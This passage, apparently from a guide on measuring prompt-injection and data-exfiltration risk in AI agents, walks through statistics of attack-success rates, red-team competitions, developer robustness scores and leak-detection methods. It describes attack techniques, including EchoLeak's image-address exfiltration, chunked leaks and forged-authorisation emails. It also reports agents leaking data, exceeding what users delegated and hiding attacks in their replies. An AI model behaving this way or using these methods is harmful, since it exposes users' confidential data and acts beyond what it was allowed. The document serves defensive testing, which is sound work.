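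The 3/*n* rule assumes independent attempts, but testers often repeat or reword the same attack. For the 720 failed attempts in the Trajectory Labs trial, the rule would give a bound of about 0.4 percent. If all ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, however, the trial would contain only 72 independent attempts and the bound would be about 4 percent.

Most cases fall somewhere between, and survey statisticians handle them with the *design effect*. For groups of *m* attempts it is

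1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. Say a tester sends 1,000 emails, made by rewording 20 ideas 50 times each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 emails are worth about 93. If a tenth of them succeed, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, where a naive calculation gives 2.

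This changes the pump maker's result, because its 300 emails came from 20 accounts, 15 from each. With a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4 and the emails are equivalent to 125 independent ones. The upper limit on the disclosure rate then rises from under 2.5 percent to roughly 4 percent, which is above the 3 percent in the firm's claim. More emails from the same accounts would help little, because at that *ρ* they could never be equivalent to more than 200 independent ones. The firm needs more accounts and more attack ideas. It also has to take *ρ* from an earlier trial, because two successes are too few to estimate it and a trial with no successes gives no information about it.

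### Counting the same trick many times

Developers collect successful attacks partly to train their agents to resist them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent. They used two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models that learn to write injections through reinforcement learning, with a reward each time an injection works. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent on 385 tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 187 tasks and collected 4,282.

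The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three methods that were not used in training either copy. They reported the worst of the three results. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection on 19 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller collection on 11.

Their explanation is that once a generator finds a trick that works, the easiest way to earn its reward is to use the trick again on the next task. Both generators have a component meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that the generator could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successes may therefore reveal only a few weaknesses, as in the example of the 20 reworded ideas, and an agent that learns to resist those attacks is still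 vulnerable to others.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies accounted for attacks from an outside collection. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages. The researchers' own generator, which earns an extra reward for working attacks that use a new strategy, reached about 0.60. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody has compared the scores with human judgements, and the researchers do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

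Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises customers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testers covered. This is a good question, but the answer depends on how finely the vendor divides techniques. Testers can also get more variety by blocking each weakness as soon as they find it. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor from Google and Michigan State University that does this, for instance by temporarily restricting the tool through which a planted instruction arrived, so that the auditor has to search elsewhere.

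### What 40 tasks can show

In the PIPETTE experiment, 19 of 40 is 47.5 percent and 11 of 40 is 27.5, a difference of 20 points. If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106,

or 10.6 points. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 1 point in the opposite direction to 41 points, and it just includes no difference at all.

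However, both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so it is better to compare them only on the tasks where their results differed. If all 11 tasks that defeated one copy also defeated the other, the results differ on eight tasks, and the same copy did better on all eight. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. If no task defeated both copies, one copy did better on 19 tasks and the other on 11, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. We can't tell from the totals alone which case is closer to the truth.

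The researchers ran the comparison in four settings, using two models and two training methods. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of them, but two of those gaps were only one and two tasks, and in the fourth setting the larger collection did better by one task. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more collected attacks make an agent safer, but much weaker reason to think that they make it less safe.

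He and colleagues also picked the 40 tasks from those on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, because the stronger attacks take about 250 tries per task, too many to run on all 420. They describe the result as a stress test of known weak spots, so 47.5 percent should not be read as the rate for agents in general. When differences are this small, reports should include the interval. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) does so for an experiment on renaming an agent's tools. One change raised the attack success rate by 0.88 points, with an interval from −1.00 to +2.76, so it may have had no effect.

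### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Testers can run a fixed list of attacks with little effort and repeat it exactly, so it is useful for checking whether something has broken. It is much weaker evidence of security, because a defence may stop only the attacks on the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks raised most of the rates above 90 percent. For two defences, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request, the rate rose from as low as 1 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95 percent.

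CAISI found a similar jump with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest older attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent. The new attack's success on the held-out tasks showed that it was not merely fitted to particular examples, and it also worked in the other three AgentDojo settings.

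An "adaptive" attacker may know how the defence works and design the attack around it, or may send attacks repeatedly and improve them from the responses. He and colleagues separate these two abilities, and their test of PIPETTE gave attackers the second but not much of the first. The attackers had around 250 tries per task and could see everything the agent did, but they ran on a small model and used standard instructions that did not mention PIPETTE. They still hijacked one trained agent on 4 of the 40 tasks, while the same search hijacked the untrained agent on 37. The researchers acknowledge that a better-funded attacker might do more damage.

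An automated attacker may also have been trained against models other than the one being tested. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs and inserted attacks from Shade, a model it had trained to write injections. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so another developer's model might resist the attacks only because it differs from Claude. The report advises caution when comparing models on this test.

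How strong the attacker should be depends on the question the test is meant to answer. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they put no tight limit on computing power. They argue that a defence is not secure if a day of computing on a GPU cluster can break it. The pump maker wants to know how often a supplier with two people, two weeks and $2,000 would succeed. A low success rate at that budget can be true and useful even if an attacker with more resources would get through, provided the firm reports the budget with the rate.

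### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define the quantity they want to estimate before they count anything: the exact criterion of success, the range of goals attackers might have, and the conditions under which attackers work. Without these definitions, a reader cannot tell whether two rates measure the same thing. Testers also need to break down averages that cover several goals. CAISI's five planted tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Readers could not tell from the 57 percent average success rate that the file theft rarely worked or that running a malicious program often did.

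The pump maker needs a paragraph to report a rate that others can interpret. Two of 300 attack emails drew replies that disclosed a rival's price because a buyer failed to stop them, and the defenders caught one of the two. The emails came from 20 accounts and shared an unknown number of underlying ideas. A person read every draft to decide whether it was harmful. The attackers were two people with two weeks and $2,000, who knew that the firm used an agent and saw its replies but not its drafts. The buyers stopped 28 of 30 harmful drafts. The agent properly answered 82 percent of the ordinary questions in the attack emails, and the firm also reports this figure for the week without attacks. The upper limit on the disclosure rate is about 2.5 percent if the emails were independent and about 4 percent if those from the same account were slightly alike. The firm's claim should be compared with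 the second limit, which does not support it.

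## Measuring resistance to prompt injection

Both disclosures in the pump maker's trial began with text that an attacker had planted in an email, so the testers could easily classify them as prompt injections. Other cases are harder to classify, and testers who classify them differently will report different rates for the same agent.

### Injection, fraud and honest mistakes

The pump maker's testers can count a prompt injection when text planted to steer the agent makes it do something the user neither asked for nor allowed. This leaves out jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. It also leaves out honest mistakes that may lead the agent to do the wrong thing, such as when the buyer types 500 valves but wants 50, or a supplier's clerk asks for confirmations to be sent to a mailbox that closed last year.

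Suppose the pump maker sends castings to a supplier for machining, and an email in that supplier's name asks for the next batch to go to a new address. The purchasing agent changes the shipping order. The supplier may have moved, or a thief may have written the email to get the castings. The email may also contain an instruction in white type, which the buyer will never see, to make the change and keep quiet about it.

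The white line is an injection under any definition. The thief's plain email is harder to classify because it could match the honest one word for word. If the buyer has told the agent to keep suppliers' addresses up to date from their emails, the agent did what she asked, and the thief committed ordinary fraud by deceiving it about a fact, as he might have deceived her. If she has only allowed it to answer questions about price, the thief has made it do something she never allowed, and his email is an injection even though it contains no trick aimed at software. An honest email could also lead the agent to exceed that narrower permission, and the testers should then record an agent error rather than an attack.

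The email alone isn't enough to establish who really wrote it or what the buyer allowed. Testers know who wrote the test emails because they write them themselves, but they have to decide what the buyer allowed before the trial starts. They also need to include some legitimate address changes, to detect an agent that ignores every such request.

### The 2025 competition

The largest counts of successful injections come from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan, the company behind Shade, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid, in 44 simulated deployments with simulated tools. In one, the agent is a medical clerk that may discuss only the current patient's records, and the participant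 has to get it to hand over someone else's. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and experts from AISI settled appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7 percent, probably because that figure divides by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Only the higher figure comes with a breakdown by type of attack:

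| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks (%) | Indirect attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0 | none |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

In the direct attacks, the participant typed to the agent as its user, so only the indirect column matters for the purchasing agent. Indirect attacks succeeded more often in every category where people tried both, so the mix of goals doesn't explain the gap. But because participants chose what to attack, some of the gap could come from easier scenarios or more skilled attackers.

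Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from the results, taking up to five strong attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700 out of a possible 4,840. They ran it on 19 models, including two that nobody had attacked during the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attack per scenario made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100 percent. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks, and a supplier attempting prompt injection for the first time would do worse.

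Choosing a more capable model did not reliably improve resistance to prompt injection. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attacks did not improve proportionally. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

### The competition that required concealment

Dziemian and colleagues report a competition on the same platform that covered only indirect injection. It ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shop's systems, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

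Each scenario started partway through a conversation, after the user had asked for something ordinary and the agent had begun work. The participant wrote part of the next thing the agent read. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. The action always resembled the agent's task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. After reading the participant's text, the agent had one turn, in which it could use several tools. Participants could try again with new text but couldn't reply to the agent.

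A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model, so 34 of the 41 scenarios required concealment.

Requiring the reply to pass as well cuts the measured success rate by about half for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about three quarters for Claude Opus 4.5. About 16 percent of attempts against Gemini produced the harmful action, and the reply also passed in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives a success rate of 8.5 percent. With Opus, the reply passed in only 24 percent of such cases, so its published success rate of 0.5 percent implies harmful actions in about 2 percent of attempts.

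Other models fell between these two, with 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all the models, participants succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts on tool use, 3.1 percent on computer use and 2.5 percent on coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were instead weakest on computer use, at 16.2 and 1.1 percent, against 8.9 and 0.6 on tool use. The tool-use figures are the relevant ones for choosing the purchasing agent's model. The coding scenarios came from real working sessions, and the organisers suspect that they resembled the models' safety training more than the other scenarios did.

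The published 95 percent intervals for the three settings are less than half a percentage point wide. They were calculated as if the attempts were independent, but about 50 of the 464 participants produced roughly 88 percent of the activity, so the real uncertainty must be larger. The organisers also turned off the filters that some vendors run in front of their models, and disabled extended reasoning on ten of the 13 models. Customers who use both might see lower attack success rates.

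### Low rates and broken agents

Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the organisers left out four pilot scenarios). It faced an average of 324 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in each scenario would have been about 80 percent, and participants would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. The lower actual number suggests that many scenarios were much harder than average, or that people gave up on them early. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 530 attempts per scenario, enough for about 45 successes in each at its average rate, and it failed in all 37.

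The same arithmetic explains why participants in the 2025 competition broke every agent in every scenario. Each pairing of model and scenario received about 1,860 attempts on average, which at a 3.4 percent success rate gives more than 60 successes.

The number of agents broken at least once therefore depends heavily on how long people kept trying. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success and loses almost nothing by failing. It fits the pump maker's competitors less well, because a supplier who sends 324 strange emails will probably lose his account before one works.

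The success rate per attempt is also flawed, because it averages beginners with experts and counts every failed draft of an attack that later worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had first worked on, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A competitor who reused an attack that had already worked on Opus 4.5 would have had a chance of success closer to one in two than one in 200, at least until the model or its surroundings changed.

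The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants knew more than real attackers usually do. But unskilled attempts lower the average, so a skilled attacker could achieve a higher rate.

### Scores from the developers

Developers publish their own figures when they release a model. OpenAI attacks its models with an automated system called GPT-Red and reports the share of attacks a model withstands. In the pump maker example, OpenAI's direct test corresponds to a buyer who tries to override the developer's rules, and its indirect test corresponds to a supplier who plants text in an email.

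The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Cross took the indirect-injection figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, so they are less certain than the rest.

| Model | Direct attacks withstood | Indirect attacks withstood | Reported by |
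|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 99.95% | 96.23% | TechRepublic (direct), OpenAI (indirect) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Luna | not given | 95.80% | Cross |

GPT-6 Sol fails against about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35, though its two scores look close. A firm that read only the direct score would badly underestimate the risk from its incoming mail.

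The failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 18. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the drop partly reflects how well Astra learned to resist an attacker used in its training. Gray Swan, an outside tester, found a smaller improvement. It ran 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions against both models and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. That chance was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra, a factor of about three. The attacks were also a fixed set that nobody had adapted to Astra.

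Astra's 8.5 percent matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition, but Gemini's figure is per attempt and Astra's is per 15 attempts. If all scenarios were equally difficult, Astra's rate would be about 0.6 percent per attempt. Because difficulty varies, the true average is somewhere between 0.6 and 8.5 percent, and the published figure is not enough to calculate it.

Scores also depend on the route an attack takes. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on OpenAI's older test of injections through connected services and 0.910 on the one involving function calls. OpenAI has since dropped both tests because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

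Anthropic has published attack success rates by number of attempts, and the blog Superalign gives its figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, under attack from Shade. When the agent operated a screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. The 78.6 and 57.1 percent rates match 11 and eight out of 14 scenarios, so the safeguards may have stopped the attacks in only three scenarios.

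### The argument from context

Training has improved all these scores, but it might not bring them to 100 percent. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an autonomous agent will always have to trade some security for some usefulness. They start from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

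Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the theory to an agent's actions. Their argument, with the pump maker's castings as the example, goes as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as whether the supplier has really moved, and the wording of a request doesn't settle them.
2. To do its job, an agent has to act on some claims it finds in outside material.
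3. The agent can verify some of these claims but not all.
4. An attacker can make a false claim that the agent cannot verify and that looks exactly like a true one.
5. The agent then has identical information in an honest situation and a hostile one, so it must act with the same probability in both.

If that probability is *p*, the agent wrongly obeys the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly turns away the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to one:

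*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

An agent that accepts 90 percent of the address changes it can't verify will accept 90 percent of the convincing theft attempts and refuse 10 percent of the honest requests. More training can change the acceptance rate, *p*, but it can't make both errors small. The defender can only choose which error the agent makes more often.

The mathematics is sound, so any dispute has to be about the premises. The third and fourth are the most open to challenge, because a firm can often add a check. For example, the buyer can phone the supplier on the number in her files, and then the honest and hostile cases no longer look alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check can remove such a pair of cases, and that the theorem does not show that one exists in every deployment. They reply that each check covers only some claims, that an attacker can keep inventing new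 claims, and that the problem will grow as agents do more without supervision.

The second premise doesn't hold for every action. No email from a supplier could make it appropriate to send him a rival's prices, so the pump maker loses nothing by banning it outright, and an attacker has no legitimate request to imitate. But suppliers do move, so some requests to change an address are legitimate. The argument therefore applies to only some of the agent's tasks, and a firm can identify those tasks before it decides what the agent may do on its own.

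Even where the argument applies, the two errors seldom cost the same. Suppose one address change request in 200 is a theft, a theft costs the firm $20,000, and holding an honest request for a phone call costs $50. Accepting every request costs an average of $100 per request, and holding every request costs about $50. The firm should hold them all, even though it loses some of the convenience it bought the agent for.

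A critic could also object that a thief who emails a false address has committed fraud, which fools people too, and that calling it prompt injection makes the conclusion true almost by definition. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would answer that many familiar injections already work by supplying a false fact about who is speaking or what the user has approved, so there is no clear line between fraud and prompt injection. Classifying cases by what the user allowed helps testers sort them, but the castings are lost either way. A sensible report would give both rates.

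### Evidence from hardened models

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested Meta's SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other it said an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the right response was to send nothing. The original Llama replied to 54.0 percent of the emails claiming authorisation and 49.8 percent of the neutral ones. SecAlign did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 percent.

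This is good evidence that training against injection doesn't teach a model the limits of its task. It is weaker evidence that false claims of authority fool agents, because the claim raised the rate of unwanted replies by only three or four percentage points in either model. Most of the unwanted replies would have been sent without the claim.

Neither Llama nor SecAlign sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier contest. The researchers had also asked the models to flag suspicious content, and Llama flagged 89.8 percent of the injections while SecAlign flagged 54.6 percent. Security staff who rely on an agent's warnings could lose information by switching to SecAlign, the hardened model. In the competition with the concealment rule, the open-weight models, including SecAlign, were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

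The strongest result for the argument comes from an adaptive attack in which researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model and revise them after each failure, with up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent when the emails weren't revised. The successful emails typically contained invented evidence that the user had already agreed. But the researchers had instructed the assistant to act on its own and not to ask the user whether to send, which removed the check that would have exposed the lie. The result applies to fully autonomous agents, and the purchasing agent isn't fully autonomous.

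Two of their other experiments are more encouraging. In one, agents received requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of them with no earlier exchanges and 7.0 percent after seeing several legitimate requests, while GPT-5.4 went from 36.2 to 24.5 percent. In the other, one email thread combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, to email someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user stated that outside emails needed approval, the figures fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Neither experiment involved an attacker, so a plain rule might work less well against someone trying to get round it.

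GPT-6 Astra's high scores are consistent with both the argument and the 96.7 percent figure. The model came out after these experiments, and OpenAI's published percentages don't separate attacks that an agent could recognise from lies it had no means of checking. The pump maker can separate them in its own trial. Its testers could send address changes in matched pairs, one true and one false, with nothing in the text to tell them apart, and record whether the agent accepts each request, refuses it or passes it to the buyer. An agent that accepts both at the same rate behaves as the theorem predicts. The firm should care more about how many requests the agent passes on and whether the buyer then phones to check them.

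## Measuring resistance to data exfiltration

A prompt injection test can stop once the agent has obeyed the planted text, but a data exfiltration test has to continue until the testers know whether protected data reached someone who isn't entitled to them. The pump maker's testers therefore need to write down beforehand which data are protected and who may receive each item. Otherwise they can't tell whether a price in an outgoing email is a leak or a confirmation to the supplier who quoted it.

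Injection is only one cause of leaks, so the testers should also search the outgoing mail from the week without attacks. The buyers approve about 1,800 messages that week, and if one in 500 contained a rival's price, there would be more leaks than the attackers caused in two weeks.

### Four steps from the database to the recipient

When an agent leaks data, four things have happened, and the testers can record each one:

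1. The agent could read the data. Testers record which protected items were within its reach and which it looked up.
2. Something steered it towards disclosure. They record what it had just read and the first action that departed from its task.
3. It composed an outgoing action, such as an email, a web request or a link in its answer. They keep the full content and the destination, even if the action went no further.
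4. The channel let the action through. They record what arrived, and which safeguard stopped the rest.

If each *p* is the share of cases that pass a step after passing the ones before it, the leak rate is

*L* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so closing off any one step completely is enough.

Many tests skip the first step, when the agent fetches the data. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 cases, scores both what agents fetch beyond the needs of the task and what they disclose. In 44 cases, the sensitive text was explicitly marked confidential. Three of the ten agents disclosed less in those cases, and the other seven disclosed more, fetched more, or both. The sample is small, but it gives the pump maker little reason to think that marking prices "confidential" could replace restricting access to the database.

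Attempted and completed attacks also need separate counts. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with access to mock private files against 306 hostile web pages and messages. On imitation BBC pages, a browser agent running GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 94.7 percent of runs and completed it in 49.1 percent. Some of those tasks were leaks and others were unauthorised actions. The attempt rate is the better warning, because an agent that fails through clumsiness may succeed after its next upgrade.

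### The same model behind different limits

Suppose the testers send 500 attack emails to an agent that can read every supplier's prices. They leave out the buyer's approval step so that they test only the software. In 100 cases the agent looks up a rival supplier's price, and in 60 of those it writes a message containing that price. It addresses 45 of the messages to an outside mailbox and 15 to the supplier who emailed it. The testers then pass the same 60 messages through a mail gateway under three different settings.

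| Limit on outgoing mail | Messages with a rival's price | Messages that arrive | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 12% |
| Only addresses in the supplier file | 60 | 15 | 3% |
| The same, and no other supplier's price in figures | 60 | 3 | 0.6% |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. The last three messages get through because they give the price in words or as a percentage of the supplier's own quotation.

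These rates depend on what the attackers know. Once they learn about the address rule, they will ask for the price in the reply. If all 60 messages had done that, the rate in the second row would be back at 12 percent. The testers should also count the legitimate messages each setting stops, such as the first email to a new supplier.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at eBay in which an agent built on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, summarised web pages containing planted instructions to send a secret to an outside server. With no defence, a request reached the server in all 30 runs. When the software allowed requests only to approved sites, the model still tried in all 30 runs, but nothing arrived. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content was much less effective, and 20 of 30 runs still produced a request.

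The setup favoured the attacker because the secret was in the model's context and the model had minimal instructions. More runs would add little evidence about the approved list, which gives the same result for the same address every time. The list's protection depends on whether an attacker can find a route through an approved site, and Lan and colleagues accept that some attackers could.

### Marker data and the receiving end

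Testers plant *marker data*, invented values that exist nowhere else, so that they can recognise a leak. The pump maker's testers could add an imaginary supplier to the price database, with a valve at $418.37, and search for that figure in everything that leaves the firm. If it turns up in an attacker's mailbox, it almost certainly came from the database. If the testers change the price every day, the leaked figure also shows which day the agent read it. Markers should look like ordinary data, because a model may treat an obviously fake value differently from a real one.

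Testers can detect leaks most reliably by checking the mailbox or server that the attackers control. Lan and colleagues counted leaks this way across 480 runs with varied attacks, and a request arrived in 423. Testers who read only the agent's answers to its user would have missed 95 percent of the successful attacks, because those answers looked harmless. In 120 runs on pages with no planted text, the server received nothing, which rules out stray traffic as an explanation. But a request can still arrive with an empty or invented value, so testers have to open it and look for the marker.

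### Partial, encoded and summarised leaks

Exact matching can miss leaked information. For example, a search for $418.37 misses "a little under $420". *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports a check of 200 samples for both exact matches and leaks of meaning. Of these, 88 leaked by both measures, 12 leaked useful information without an exact match, and 100 leaked nothing. Exact matching alone would have given a leak rate of 44 percent instead of 50 percent.

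*AgentLeak* (2026) combines three checks for leaked data. One program searches for planted markers, another searches for data in known formats such as card numbers, and a language model judges whether the remaining text discloses anything in paraphrase. The model missed 7.4 percent of leaks in a calibration set and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of harmless texts. Since real leaks may be rare, many flagged texts could still be harmless, so a person should read whatever the model flags.

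Cruder automatic checks may not suit business data. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compares six judges on 26,854 stored outputs and also examines simpler signals. One check requires a word such as "password", "secret" or "key" to appear, and another treats a general safety model's "unsafe" verdict as a sign of leakage. Either could miss the leak of a supplier's valve price.

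An attacker can also have the agent send a secret in pieces. When Lan and colleagues tested this with four pieces, a request reached the server in 77 percent of runs, compared with 99 percent when the agent sent the secret whole. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26 percent of runs, compared with 97 percent when the secret was whole. A filter or tester that checks each message separately could miss most of these leaks, so testers should combine everything one recipient received before scoring it.

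The published figures for pieces need some caution. By the paper's definition, a leak in the first request also counts as a leak within the first three, so the rate for three requests can't be lower than the rate for one. But the paper gives 16 percent for three requests and 26 percent for one.

For partial leaks, testers can score how far a disclosure narrows the possibilities. If *N* values were equally likely before it and *n* remain afterwards, the recipient has gained

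log₂(*N* / *n*)

bits of information. Say a rival's gasket could cost anything from $4.00 to $4.99, which is 100 possible prices. A reply revealing that it costs less than $4.50 leaves 50 of them and is worth one bit, while the exact price is worth about 6.6. The firm can then set a threshold for what counts as a leak, and report the smaller disclosures instead of discarding them.

### EchoLeak, a leak without a click

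In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, send internal data to an outsider. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure, and the attack closely follows the four steps. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. The email got past Microsoft's injection filter by addressing its instructions to the human recipient, as ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its answer contained an image address with the data written into it. The application showing the answer tried to load the image, which sent the address and the data in it to the outsider.

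Microsoft allowed images to load only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and this service passed the data on. The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same product, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, that worked only if the user clicked a link.

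Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports different severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, neither of which measures how often an attack succeeds.

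The fourth step shows that the system under test has to include the program that displays the agent's answers, since Copilot itself never sent anything. Testers also have to try each approved destination to see whether it forwards data elsewhere.

The customer's own logs may not show the leak. The same 2026 analysis describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a user's Gmail and send the data to an attacker's site. Because the request came from the provider's side, it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's monitoring.

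### The AgentDojo banking study

How often agents leak what they have read depends on the data and on the task. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested both on the simulated bank in AgentDojo. AgentDojo's own attacks asked only for data in material the attacker controlled. The new attacks asked the agent to email out any data it had seen while doing its task. Each of six models faced 64 cases, which paired 16 customer tasks with four requests: a password alone, a password with one other detail, a password with two other details, and other details without a password.

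Most models leaked some data in about 20 percent of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40 percent. The request that didn't ask for a password worked best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with it 93 percent of the time and Llama 4 did so 55 percent of the time. Asking only for a password failed against every model except Llama 4.

Attacks that asked for a password along with other details succeeded more often, but mainly because a leak of any one item counted as success. When the researchers counted only passwords, attacks asking for one extra detail got a password from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 3 of 16 cases (18.75 percent) and from Llama 4 in 2 of 16 (12.5 percent). With two extra details, four of the six models leaked a password at least once. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models are less cautious when asked for several items together. They also suggest that models are cautious with data that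 look secret, and a supplier's price looks like any other number in a purchasing email.

The researchers then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Leaks were most common when the customer wanted account information, a profile change or a security setting, and less common for payments and questions about spending. They suggest this is because retrieving data for a customer closely resembles retrieving it for a thief. Cao and colleagues found a similar effect with email. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 16.67 percent of cases when its user wanted a summary, and in 96.67 percent when the user had asked it to reply to messages, which the purchasing agent does all day.

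The defences held up unevenly on the larger set:

| Defence on GPT-4o | Leak rate, 16 tasks | Leak rate, 48 tasks | Tasks completed without attack, 16 tasks | Tasks completed without attack, 48 tasks |
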